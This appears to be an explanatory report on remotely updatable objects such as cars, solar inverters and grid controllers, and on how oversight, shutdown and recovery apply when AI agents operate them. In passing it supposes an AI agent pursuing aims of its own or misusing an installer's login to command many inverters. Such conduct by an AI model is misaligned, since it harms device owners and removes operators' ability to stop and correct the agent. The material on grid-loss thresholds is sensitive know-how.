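# Remotely updatable everyday objects and human control over AI agents

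## How everyday objects came to be changed by software from a distance

A remotely updatable object is a physical product, such as a car, door lock, thermostat or solar inverter, whose maker or operator can change how it works over a network after it is sold. A small computer inside runs firmware, the stored software that controls the hardware. The computer stays connected to the maker's or operator's servers, called the back end, and receives commands and new software from them. All the devices that one back end can command or update together form a fleet.

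Cars show how much of an object remote updates can change. Mihalascu's October 2026 overview, *Yes, Your Car Needs Software Updates. Even After You Buy It*, describes dozens of electronic control units in a modern car, which manage the engine, transmission, airbags, climate control and other functions. Some makers can update only the navigation and entertainment systems wirelessly. Others can update much more of the car, though certain repairs still need a workshop.

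AI agents can use the same connections. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, including tools that operate devices. An agent may misbehave because it makes an error, follows a stranger's instructions or pursues aims of its own. People then have to find out what it is doing with the device, stop it and get the device working again. Remote control of the device might help or hinder them, and it is not obvious in advance which.

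### From a server to a moving part

A program can unlock a Tesla on its owner's behalf. Tesla's *Vehicle Commands*, a manual for outside programmers, describes the software steps. The car must already hold the program's virtual key, a cryptographic credential. The program sends its request to the Vehicle Command Proxy, software that signs the request with that key and passes it to Tesla's servers. The request then travels over a mobile network to a computer in the car, which ignores it if the signature is missing. (Most business vehicles, and Model S and X cars from before 2021, do not need the proxy.) If the signature is valid, the computer signals a small motor in the door, which moves the latch. The motor is the actuator, the part that turns a signal into movement.

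Other commands on Tesla's list start the car, open the trunk, cap the speed and work the garage door, all without anyone near the car having to touch anything. Several commands work only under certain conditions. The horn sounds only when the car is in park, and the charging port stays shut if the car is in gear. To close the windows on most models, the sender must supply coordinates showing that the user is nearby. This location check is weaker than the check for park because the sender could provide false coordinates, while the car can establish for itself whether it is in park.

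### Commands, updates and lapses

A remote command, such as one that unlocks a car door, makes a device act immediately without changing its software. An over-the-air update sends new software through the network, which may change anything the device does from then on. An object can also change without anyone sending it anything, when a subscription, certificate or permission it relies on expires or when it loses its connection.

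In late November 2025, Porsches in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities suffered sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery after losing the satellite link to their alarm modules, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. The module, called the Vehicle Tracking System, could immobilise a car automatically when it lost its connection, according to ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025), which put the number of cars in the hundreds. Whatever broke the link, the cars stopped because of a rule installed at the factory. Some owners restarted their cars by disabling or rebooting the module. A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, thought someone might have caused the outage deliberately, but no evidence emerged, and Porsche denied any involvement, as heise online's *Porsche in Russia* noted.

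Any of these routes can produce a remote disable, which is a command, update or expired permission that stops a device from working. Expiry can also be useful. A guest's access to a Tesla through the phone app ends automatically when someone drives the car with a key card, so the owner doesn't have to remember to revoke it.

### Signing keys

An update can change anything the software controls, so makers protect it more heavily than a single command. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes the usual process. The firmware's author writes the new version and a manifest, a small file stating which devices the firmware fits, how recent it is and where to download it. The author signs the manifest and uploads both files to a server. A tracking service tells the device that an update exists. The device checks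 the manifest, downloads the firmware, verifies it, stores it and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs first, then verifies the firmware again and starts it.

The signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The maker keeps the private key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of the file. Each device holds the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If even one bit of the file changes, the check fails. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes a hierarchy for the car industry in which the carmaker's root key authorises intermediate keys that sign the firmware. This lets a supplier sign its own part without holding the root key. The car may also check the computer delivering the update. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes a control unit that issues a challenge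 and accepts new software only after the updating computer has answered it correctly.

Much therefore depends on keeping a few private keys secret. Moran calls an update "authorized remote code execution", and remote code execution is the security term for what intruders most want to achieve. Medam and Bruce warn that someone who stole the keys could send malicious firmware with a valid signature to vehicles on a large scale. They also list using one key for several product lines as a common mistake. This makes possible a common-cause failure, in which many devices fail together because they share a software version, a key or a server.

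A valid signature also doesn't show that the software is any good. On 13 November 2023, the electric truck maker Rivian sent out an update that disrupted its vehicles' infotainment system. A Rivian executive blamed a "fat finger" that had sent out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates, Green Car Reports wrote. The company noticed within two hours and cancelled the update, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Owners had to start the installation themselves, which probably kept that number down. Rivian at first expected to repair the trucks by hand, but this proved unnecessary, according to a correction by 404 Media, and the fix went out over the air.

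Many smaller devices have no such check. Moran expects connected devices to update without user involvement, partly because they often have no screen on which to ask the user. For critical infrastructure, however, Moran also describes a stricter option, in which a device can reject firmware unless both the firmware's author and the device's operator have signed it.

### Two copies and the way back

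A device that loses power during an update, or receives a faulty one, may be bricked, meaning that it can't start or accept new software and someone must repair or replace it by hand. Moran finds that a bootloader can recover from invalid firmware in only two ways, by selecting a different, valid copy already on the device or by obtaining a new one. Designers generally avoid updating the bootloader itself, because a failed update could disable both recovery methods.

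Phones made storing a second copy of the software familiar. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes dividing a phone's storage into two slots, A and B. A phone running from B marks A as unbootable, writes the new version there while the owner keeps using the phone, and rereads it to check that it matches the expected result. The phone then marks A as the slot to start from next. If the new system starts and passes its checks after the restart, a program marks A as successful. If several attempts fail, the bootloader goes back to B, which still holds the old version. This is called a rollback. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey, reports that wireless updates of a vehicle's core software usually include a rollback mechanism too.

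The bootloader automatically falls back to the old version only when the new one fails to start or fails an integrity check. Software that starts normally but makes a vehicle brake badly would pass both tests, and someone would have to notice the problem. The old copy also lasts only until the next update overwrites it. The process is designed to be unobtrusive. Android's documentation says users might not know that an update is in progress, and Google's software typically does not show them afterwards whether the phone started the new version or fell back to the old one.

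Blocking old software for security can make it harder to recover from a bad update. An attacker who cannot forge a signature may instead send the device an old, validly signed version with a known security flaw. Medam and Bruce consider anti-rollback protection essential to prevent this. The device keeps a counter in protected memory that can only go up, and it rejects any version older than the counter allows. A maker can preserve the ability to recover from a failed update by raising the counter only after the new version has been shown to work. Once the counter has gone up, however, an owner who preferred the earlier version cannot return to it, and a maker that discovers a fault later has to write a new version rather than reissue the old one.

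### Open or shut

Power and networks eventually fail, so someone has to decide in advance what a lock will do when that happens. A magnetic lock holds a door only while current flows, so it opens in a power cut. Locksmiths call this fail-safe, and it lets people escape a fire. An electric latch that needs current to retract stays locked, which is called fail-secure and keeps burglars out. One door can often provide both benefits, with a latch that stays locked from the outside and an inside handle that retracts it. The handle is a mechanical override, a physical part that works whatever the software does.

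A lock that loses its network connection still has power and a working computer, but it cannot reach the server that decides who may enter. Depending on its software, it may open, stay shut, or check a stored list of permitted users. Checking a stored list keeps some local control, meaning the lock can still be operated on the spot without the back end. The Porsche module locked the car when it lost its connection, presumably because a thief might begin by cutting the link. That is reasonable for one stolen car, but less reasonable when hundreds of cars lose their satellite connection in the same week.

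### A car that stopped sooner

In this section, an object is predictable if someone who inspects it today can tell how it will behave tomorrow. An ordinary hammer is predictable, and so was a car with purely mechanical brakes, apart from wear and tear.

In May 2018 the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports declined to recommend the Tesla Model 3, partly because of its brakes. From 60 miles per hour the car took 152 feet (46 metres) to stop, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup and 25 feet more than Tesla's own Model X. Fortune (2018) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that an over-the-air update could fix this. About a week after the first results, Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 brake test* reported that the updated car stopped in 133 feet (41 metres), 19 feet less than before. Tesla said it had changed the antilock braking software to adapt to different conditions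 and to variations in how drivers use the brakes. Consumer Reports then recommended the car. Its director of auto testing, Jake Fisher, had tested more than 1,000 cars in 19 years and had never seen one improve its track performance through an over-the-air update.

The change was an improvement, since stopping 19 feet shorter can prevent a collision, but it also made a careful inspection out of date within days. Nothing in the published account suggests that the brake hardware changed, and the testers learned the new stopping distance by driving the car and measuring again. They also found that the touchscreen controls for the mirrors and steering wheel worked differently, apparently as part of the same update. Remote updates can also make a car more dangerous, as happened in October 2025, when a carmaker sent one that cut power in moving Jeeps.

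Predictability is therefore not the same as safety, since a Model 3 that could not be updated remotely would have kept needing 152 feet to stop. But owners of the updatable car could no longer tell how it would brake just by examining it, because that now depended partly on what Tesla would send next.

### Tethered appliances and the world-sized robot

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had described this bargain ten years earlier in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008). He applied the term "tethered appliances" to devices that are easy to use, hard for their owners to modify and easy for their vendors to change from afar. An old toaster keeps the same features after it is sold, while a tethered appliance may well gain new ones. But because the vendor can revise the device at any moment, ownership becomes what Zittrain calls contingent, closer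 to renting.

Zittrain's main example is a court order from August 2006. A Texas jury had found that the satellite company EchoStar infringed patents of the video-recorder maker TiVo, and the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units that customers already had. The order covered millions of boxes in people's living rooms. EchoStar could have complied by loading one update onto its central server and waiting for the boxes to check in. The order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote, but his point was that it could be carried out at all. No court would send officers from house to house to collect video recorders, and the expense of doing so had protected owners until tethering removed it.

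Zittrain feared that tethered devices would crowd out computers that anyone can reprogram. A critic of the book on the blog Technology Liberation Front called this a false choice, since tethered and open devices can exist side by side. The criticism is persuasive as a forecast about computing in general, but it is less helpful to someone who already owns a tethered car and cannot easily replace its software with an open version.

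In February 2016, the security technologist Bruce Schneier worried in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* that people were building a world-sized robot without noticing. He compared networked sensors to eyes and ears, actuators to hands and feet, and the software between them, much of it on distant servers, to a brain. People might turn off small pieces of this robot, he wrote, but most of it would always be on. The comparison exaggerates how unified the devices are, and Schneier himself said that the robot would have no single mind and many different controllers. But it is close to literal for a single fleet of devices, which one back end controls.

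A year later, in *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, Schneier contrasted two approaches to safety. Builders of aircraft and medical devices use testing and certification to try to get things right the first time, because mistakes kill people, while software companies release early and patch fast. Both approaches had come to apply to cars. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million of them in 2015 over a software vulnerability, while Tesla sent a security patch to its Model S cars overnight in September 2016. Schneier thought Tesla's way sounded right, but asked what vulnerabilities the patching channel itself might create.

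In December 2023, Schneier returned to the robot in *Trusted and Trustworthy AI*, this time with a large language model controlling it. He wrote that these models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, were good at dealing with systems designed for humans, and he expected developers to begin connecting them to sensors and actuators in 2024. AI assistants now operate household devices in this way. Zittrain's tether connected a device to an identifiable company that could be reached through legal channels. When an AI agent chooses the commands, that company may not know in advance what commands its own back end will send to the device.

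### Overseeing, shutting down, recovering

Human control over a remotely updatable object, and over an AI agent acting through it, consists of oversight, shutdown and recovery. Oversight means knowing what the object can do and what it is doing. Shutdown means stopping the object, or whatever is operating it, soon enough to make a difference. Recovery means getting the object working again under the control of the people who depend on it. The cases that follow apply these three measures to inverters, buses, doors and robotaxis.

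People can have one of these powers without the others, and different people often have different ones. Moran's tracking service shows an operator which devices have received an update and which are still waiting, but a resident with one of those devices on the wall sees none of this. A Tesla owner can cancel a software update during the countdown, but not once installation has begun. The Russian drivers who rebooted their alarm modules carried out the recovery in their own garages, whereas the Rivian owners had to wait for Rivian to do it.

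## Solar inverters that stopped working in November 2024

A solar panel produces direct current, which flows one way. Household appliances and the public grid use alternating current, which flows back and forth, completing 50 or 60 cycles a second. An inverter converts direct current to alternating current. *60 Hurts per Second*, a study by the security company Bitdefender, explains that in a house with a grid connection, the inverter must also match the rhythm of its output to the grid's before it can safely export power. Many home inverters manage a battery as well. In a house without a grid connection, the inverter may be the only source of alternating current, so if it stops, the lights and the water pump stop too.

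Many inverters have a data logger, a small attachment that sends readings to a back end. Owners use it to check the inverter's output on their phones, and installers use it to find faults and change settings remotely.

### What the owners saw

Around 15 November 2024, some owners of inverters made by Deye, a manufacturer in Ningbo, China, found their systems stopped and a message on the screen. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity, describes a photograph of the message. The message listed Pakistan, the United States and Britain as places where the inverter was not permitted and gave a contact for each. It directed owners in the United States to Sol-Ark, a Texas company that sells inverters under its own name.

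Some owners had apparently thought they owned a Sol-Ark. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a thread on an American electricians' forum, an installer posting as solarken reported hearing of people who had bought from ordinary US distributors and learned of the problem only when the power went off. Others in the thread replied that the units were grey-market goods, meaning genuine Deye inverters imported without permission.

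The most detailed account of a recovery is a reader's comment under the BornCity post. The reader, a German with a house in Costa Rica, had no power, running water, toilet or warm meals for 16 days, until Deye supplied a code that restarted the inverter. At one point a Deye employee replied, "I'm on a business trip". This is a single unverified comment, but it shows how little an owner can do on the spot. The panels, battery and inverter were presumably all in working order, and the owner still had to wait for the manufacturer's code.

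Nobody has published a count of the inverters that stopped. Deye told the German news site heise online that "a few inverters" had displayed the message, all of them in the United States (*Photovoltaics*). BornCity collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. If any of the reports from outside US territory is right, Deye was wrong about where the problem occurred, which is some reason to doubt its "few" as well. But the public record consists of scattered individual cases, which don't support any particular larger number.

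### The quarrel over who could sell them

Deye makes inverters for Sol-Ark. A safety certificate from TUV (2023), a testing company, covers a range of Sol-Ark inverters for larger buildings and lists Deye's plant in Ningbo as the factory. According to court documents that BornCity cites secondhand, Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States since 2018. Deye sells similar models under its own brand in other countries, and some of these reached American buyers through other dealers.

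Sol-Ark had already sued two resellers in Utah over this in January 2022, for interfering with its contract. In June 2023 Sol-Ark (2023) announced a settlement in which the resellers agreed to buy only from Sol-Ark for as long as its exclusive agreement with its manufacturer lasted. Such a lawsuit affects individual dealers and leaves installed inverters running, whereas the November 2024 message reached owners who had signed nothing with either company. This is close to what Zittrain had feared from the order against EchoStar's video recorders, except that no judge had ordered it.

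Deye instead cited safety. Its contracts forbid distributors to sell products in the United States that lack certification to UL standards, the American safety standards for electrical equipment, and it told heise online that using such products could be dangerous. Two competitors, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), wrote four days after the shutdown that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests that the commercial dispute was behind the shutdown. They also promised never to disable hardware sold through their own channels, which they had a commercial reason to advertise that week. Safety and exclusivity may both have played a part, since the inverters that lacked the American certificate were also the ones that Sol-Ark had not sold.

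Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did and could not service inverters it had never sold. It offered the affected households replacements at a reduced price until the end of the year. Deye said it could not support devices in the United States because it did not sell there, but it also advised owners to contact their dealer or Deye itself.

### A remote shutdown, or a check inside the device

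The more widely reported account is that Deye switched the inverters off from China. BornCity had warned of such a shutdown before and took the episode as confirmation. According to Utility Dive's summary, Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November. Just Security's *Securing Solar* presents the episode as fact, with a Chinese manufacturer "bricking devices nationwide". "Bricking" is too strong a word if the Costa Rican account is typical, because that inverter started again after its owner entered a code.

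Deye denied that it had "remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way". It said that every Deye inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised to operate and, if the check fails, displays the message without human involvement. Deye mentioned only the message, although owners reported that the power had stopped as well.

These accounts may differ less than they seem to. If an inverter checks its authorisation against a list on Deye's servers, someone who edits the list can stop the inverter without sending it a command. If the rule is in the firmware, Deye may have installed it at the factory or added it later in an over-the-air update. Only a factory-installed rule that the inverter applies without contacting a server would fit the denial easily. The Porsche alarm modules in Russia worked roughly that way.

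There is little doubt that Deye can change its devices remotely. heise online's *Balcony power plants* describes an automatic firmware update for small Deye inverters in Germany, which installed itself even where owners had blocked an internet address to prevent it. Some of the inverters then stopped feeding in electricity, apparently those without an external safety relay that German rules required. In April 2026, a user of a South African forum wrote in *Deye COMM Error After Firmware Update* (2026) that an update sent by Deye had left an 8-kilowatt inverter showing a persistent error, which Deye's support staff later resolved. Neither case shows what happened in November 2024, but a company that can update inverters remotely could also have stopped them.

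Inverters that had never been online would provide the clearest test, because if they stopped too, the cause must have been inside them. BornCity's author, a blogger, understood Sol-Ark's statement to mean that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. That would suggest the cause came from outside, but nobody had tested it. An engineer could also copy the firmware from an affected inverter, compare it with an older copy from the same model, and look for the authorisation check and the address it contacts. The Costa Rican owner noticed different firmware on the inverter after entering the code, which suggests an update had arrived at some point, possibly weeks before the shutdown.

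Traffic records from an owner's router would show whether a message arrived just before the inverter stopped. Deye's server logs would show whether anyone had edited a list, and when. Failure times would also help, because a broadcast command would stop inverters within seconds of one another, while a periodic check would stop them over hours or days. The reports cluster around the middle of November, which makes a change from outside more likely than a rule that had been active since the inverters left the factory. However, a firmware rule with a start date could produce the same cluster, and the failures may have been more spread out than they appeared, because owners were discussing them with each other online.

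Knowing the answer would have done little for the owner of an inverter that had stopped working, because in either case Deye had written the software and held the code.

### When lost inverters matter to a grid

If a thousand 10-kilowatt inverters had stopped at once, the loss would have been 10 megawatts, which would hardly have affected a large grid. Inverters in houses without a grid connection would not have affected it at all. The effect on a grid depends on how much power is lost, how quickly, and what is left to compensate.

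Much of the cushion comes from heavy rotating machines. The generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations all turn in step, and the grid's frequency reflects their speed. When supply suddenly falls short, the machines make up the difference from their own energy of motion and slow down as they do so. At the first instant:

rate of frequency change = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

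The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 2% of its energy slows by about 1%.

Continental Europe's grid operators design their system to survive the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors, or of 600,000 home inverters producing 5 kilowatts each. If the machines on a large continental grid store 1,500 gigawatt-seconds of energy, a plausible round figure for a busy day, this loss makes the frequency start to fall at 3 × 50 / (2 × 1,500), or 0.05 hertz per second. If a small island grid stores 25 gigawatt-seconds, close to the minimum that Ireland's operators have worked with, the same loss makes its frequency start to fall 60 times as fast.

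| Inverters stopping at once (5 kW each) | Power lost | Large grid (1,500 GW·s) | Small grid (25 GW·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 MW | 0.0008 Hz/s | 0.05 Hz/s |
| 100,000 | 500 MW | 0.008 Hz/s | 0.5 Hz/s |
| 600,000 | 3 GW | 0.05 Hz/s | 3 Hz/s |

On the large grid, the frequency would need 20 seconds to drop from 50 to 49 hertz if nothing responded. At 49 hertz, automatic equipment in continental Europe starts disconnecting customers to save the rest of the system. But reserve power stations begin to respond within seconds, and the rules require their full reserve within 30. If the reserves grow steadily over those 30 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.75 hertz and levels off at 49.25, which is uncomfortable but survivable. On the small grid, the first hertz would be gone in a third of a second. (It would be an extreme event there in any case, since 3 gigawatts is around half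 of what the whole island of Ireland typically uses.)

The figure of 600,000 assumes that every inverter is producing 5 kilowatts. Under cloud, it would take several times as many to remove the same amount of power, and at night switching them off would remove no solar power. The most dangerous time is probably a sunny weekend in spring, when solar output is high, demand is low and operators have shut down many of the conventional power stations. Ordinary solar inverters lack the heavy rotating parts that help a grid withstand a sudden loss of power, so a grid that relies on them more is less able to withstand such a loss when more solar power could be lost.

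The danger to the grid depends just as much on how quickly the inverters stop. If 600,000 inverters stopped one after another over an hour, the grid would lose less than a megawatt each second, a rate of decline that operators already manage every evening as the sun goes down. An authorisation check that each device runs on its own schedule would therefore be much less dangerous to the grid than a single command to all of them, although households would lose their solar power either way. For this reason, some laws require devices to wait a random time before switching.

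The formula describes only the first moments. It leaves out repair and voltage, which can become unstable in one district while the frequency of the whole grid looks normal. Inverters that a maker can switch back on within minutes are a smaller problem than equipment whose firmware attackers have destroyed, as happened in Poland in December 2025.

### Who could switch off three gigawatts

*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the engineering consultancy DNV, commissioned by the trade association SolarPower Europe, concluded that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts of generating capacity could seriously affect Europe's grid. DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers, Western and non-Western, each controlled considerably more than that. It recommended security rules specific to remotely managed solar equipment, and limits on controlling large numbers of small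 systems from outside the EU.

Experts whom Reuters consulted put the danger point at 3 to 4 gigawatts. Europe had 338 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2024, so 3 gigawatts is less than 1% of that. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents European producers, estimates that more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar power depends on Chinese-made inverters, according to a May 2025 Reuters article reprinted by TechCentral. These figures are capacities, though, and a manufacturer's share includes older systems that may never have been online.

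An outsider might also have been able to shut down the inverters. Bitdefender's researchers started with a Deye inverter they owned and a data logger from Solarman, a Chinese company whose monitoring platform many brands use. Ordinary accounts on the platform show production and consumption, while business accounts let installers control devices and change voltage, frequency and the settings for feeding power into the grid. The researchers found flaws that gave them access to every account of either kind. Deye had used Solarman's infrastructure until 2024, when it moved its users to its own data centre, and Deye's platform also had vulnerabilities. Solarman's platform served more than 2 million solar plants with a combined capacity of 195 gigawatts, which Bitdefender put at a fifth of the world's solar output. The companies fixed the flaws after Bitdefender reported them.

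Bitdefender's subtitle, "enough solar power to run the United States", is an exaggeration. Americans use more than 400 gigawatts on average, and the 195 gigawatts of panels reach full output only in strong sun. The plants are also spread across many separate grids in more than 190 countries and territories, so no single grid could lose all of them. Still, an attacker would have needed only 3 gigawatts, about 1.5% of the total, on one grid at a sunny moment.

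The flaws were in websites and servers. The platform already offered the necessary commands to anyone with the right kind of account, so nobody had to steal a signing key or hide a component in an inverter. If an installer gave an AI agent its business login, the agent could send the same commands to devices belonging to the installer's customers. The number of devices a mistake could affect would depend on how many the account covers and whether the platform limits how many it can change at once.

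### Air conditioners and the reply from the grid engineers

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attacks in which someone takes over many air conditioners or heaters and switches them on together. Suddenly adding a gigawatt of demand affects the grid's frequency in much the same way as losing a gigawatt of supply, so their work also applies to inverters.

Their most striking result was a cascade of line failures that had little to do with frequency. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand overloaded some of the power lines. Protective equipment disconnected them, and their power moved to other lines, which overloaded in turn. In total, 263 lines failed and 86% of demand went unserved. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households and far lower than the frequency arithmetic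 would suggest.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that the outcome depends heavily on how the simulation models the grid's protections. They built a tool that simulates how protective relays and emergency procedures respond as a failure spreads, then used it to test stronger attacks than those in the earlier paper on a large North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Some of the attacks split the grid into separate parts or forced it to disconnect customers in a controlled way, but the protections prevented a general blackout across a wide variety of attacks.

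The reply is convincing about total collapse, because real grids have these protections and a model without them will overstate the damage. But a controlled disconnection still leaves some people without power. The two teams also studied different grids, and neither result necessarily applies to a small island or to a grid that runs mainly on solar power. Disconnecting a neighbourhood relieves the grid only if that neighbourhood is consuming more power than it produces, and on a sunny afternoon a street full of solar panels may be producing more than it consumes.

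### The American ban on new foreign inverters

The Reuters article of May 2025 reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents didn't list. Such devices could let someone bypass a utility's firewall. The Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the laboratories found two whose communications differed from the documentation and judged the differences unintentional and harmless. Groom reported for Reuters in February 2026 that the department still regarded any device able to communicate as a remote-access risk. Inspecting about 30 inverters can't show that millions of others have no hidden devices. A maker also doesn't need a hidden radio to shut down inverters it can reach through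 an openly documented connection, and Deye's customers had generally connected theirs themselves.

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves electronic devices that use or emit radio signals, added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes a finding by a group of agencies convened by the White House that foreign firms could exploit remote connections to turn inverters off or collect data. The law requires the FCC to list whatever the security agencies determine to be a risk. Foreign-made drones and routers were already on the list. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list grew from particular high-risk suppliers to whole categories of foreign technology.

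The same notice listed foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", meaning mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines, partly because someone might take control of them remotely. *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the category may also include automated vehicles that carry goods around warehouses, even those that follow fixed paths.

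Listing prevents new models from getting the FCC authorisation that most electronics need before anyone can import or sell them. It does not switch anything off. The FCC's *FACT SHEET* (2026) explains that people may keep using what they own, and that shops may keep importing and selling models the FCC has already approved. Listing does not affect purchases by the federal government. A manufacturer can apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval.

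The original listing covered inverters made in any foreign country that could communicate by Wi-Fi, mobile network, Bluetooth or a similar connection. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* noted that an earlier draft had reportedly covered only Chinese inverters. On 20 August the FCC (2026) narrowed the listing to inverters designed to work in parallel with the public grid. The Department of War reasoned that an inverter that cannot connect to the grid generally poses no risk to it, and that people can manage the remaining risk locally. The local effect on the household in Costa Rica, however, was 16 days without water.

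The same revision made the rule stricter in another respect. It now explicitly covers wired connections and applies to any inverter designed to accept a communication module, even if the buyer never installs one. *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, a note from another law firm, Steptoe, describes a smaller set of inverters under tighter rules. Inverters no longer count as foreign if they qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, or if they are made in the United States with more than 65% domestic components by cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

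### Keeping the update channel open

The listing nearly made it illegal for manufacturers to repair security flaws in inverters that were already installed, because those inverters would immediately have become covered equipment. Under rules in force since December 2025, equipment on the Covered List may not receive even the modest changes that the FCC normally permits after approval, including firmware updates. If that rule had applied to Solarman's devices, it would have been illegal to install any fix that needed new firmware.

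The FCC therefore issued a waiver the same day. The waiver, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), allows inverters and robots approved before the listing to receive software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029, if the updates "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include security patches and updates that keep a device working with new operating systems. The August notice confirmed that the waiver still applies under the narrower definition.

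The waiver was the sensible choice, since intruders could exploit a known flaw in an inverter that can't be repaired. But it leaves the foreign maker able to change the device, which was the danger that prompted the listing. The waiver doesn't provide for inspecting updates before they go out, and minor changes generally require no filing with the FCC. The waiver would not cover an update that disabled the inverters, but the FCC could pursue the company only after the inverters had stopped working.

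### What a rule about factories does about remote control

A rule based on place of manufacture has some logic. Experts told Reuters that Chinese companies must by law cooperate with their country's intelligence agencies. An American court also has more power over a company in Texas than over one in Ningbo. Over time, the rule will reduce the number of new inverters whose makers answer to a foreign government. But the listing applies equally to factories in Germany or South Korea, and the August determination openly refers to bringing supply chains back to the United States, so security was evidently not the only aim. Earlier in 2026, the European Union adopted a narrower rule that barred EU funds from energy projects using Chinese-made inverters.

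Where an inverter is made also doesn't reliably show who can send it commands. Deye builds inverters for Sol-Ark in Ningbo, but Sol-Ark says that it manages and updates them through its own platform and processes the data in the United States. BornCity corrected its post to say that there was no indication Deye could shut down Sol-Ark's inverters, but that Sol-Ark itself probably could. Conversely, an inverter assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts would avoid the listing even if its back end were abroad, because the listing's domestic-content test depends only on assembly and the cost of components.

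It is also unclear whether the ban would have prevented the shutdowns of November 2024. The affected inverters had entered the country outside the authorised channel and, according to Deye, lacked the required certification. Withholding approval from new models does little to stop people from importing unapproved ones.

Other proposals address remote control more directly. The Department of Energy advised owners to check which communication features their inverters have and disable those they do not need, which works wherever the inverter was built. DNV's proposal concerns where the control takes place. SunSpec, an industry body that certifies solar equipment, argues in a white paper that its standards could address the FCC's concern about unauthorised remote shutdown, provided that testers examine every remote connection. SunSpec has an interest in selling certificates, but its test would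 at least examine the connections through which someone could shut down an inverter.

Even so, a standard against unauthorised commands protects owners from intruders but does not limit the maker's control. Deye ran the authorisation system on its inverters, so they would have accepted its instruction as authorised whether it came as a command, an edited list or a rule in the firmware. An American-made inverter would do the same if its American maker had a similar dispute with a dealer.

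## Repairing grid equipment whose firmware was destroyed: Poland, December 2025

The inverter in Costa Rica needed only a code to restart because its software still worked, but no code could fix the equipment that attackers damaged in Poland on 29 December 2025. During snowstorms, they damaged controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms and attacked a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, a national team that handles computer security incidents, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, the industrial security company Dragos, which helped with the response, attributes them with moderate confidence to a group it calls ELECTRUM.

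### What the grid companies could no longer see or do

A large wind or solar farm connects to the public grid at a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage. These substations usually have no staff. The regional grid company monitors and controls them remotely through a controller called a remote terminal unit, which sends readings to the company and passes its commands to the substation's equipment.

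At most of the farms, the attackers replaced this controller's firmware with a corrupted copy, so it kept restarting and crashing. At others they deleted the controller's files. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the faulty part. They wiped some of the computers that display the substation's condition to people on site. They also changed the settings of communication devices to make them unreachable over the network, which CERT Polska thinks was meant to slow the repairs.

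The grid companies could then no longer monitor the farms or send them commands. The farms kept generating because the damaged controllers only carried messages, and the turbines and solar inverters have their own controls. To reduce a farm's output, a grid company would presumably have had to phone the owner or send someone to the substation. Losing the relays was probably more dangerous, because a relay that can't start can't disconnect a fault, although substations often have backup protection.

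Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the attack had been thwarted and that the system was never at risk. This was true of the national grid. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the grid. Someone still had to repair the equipment at each farm during the winter.

### Why nobody could send the repair over the network

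A device needs working software to install new software. The Polish controllers crashed before they could download anything, and evidently none could run from a second copy of their firmware. The communication devices at the substations were also out of order, so operators could not reach even an undamaged controller remotely until someone restored the link.

A technician therefore has to travel to the site with a replacement controller or the means to reload the old one by cable. The technician also needs a clean copy of the manufacturer's firmware and the site's own settings, such as which signal belongs to which circuit breaker. If the only backup of those settings was on a computer that the attackers wiped, someone has to work them out again. If the attackers still have access, they can destroy the new controller too.

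A maker can send an over-the-air update to 10,000 devices with little more work than sending it to ten. Repairing devices whose firmware was destroyed means visiting each one, so the work grows in proportion to the number of devices, and the pace depends on how many technicians, spare parts and clean software copies are available.

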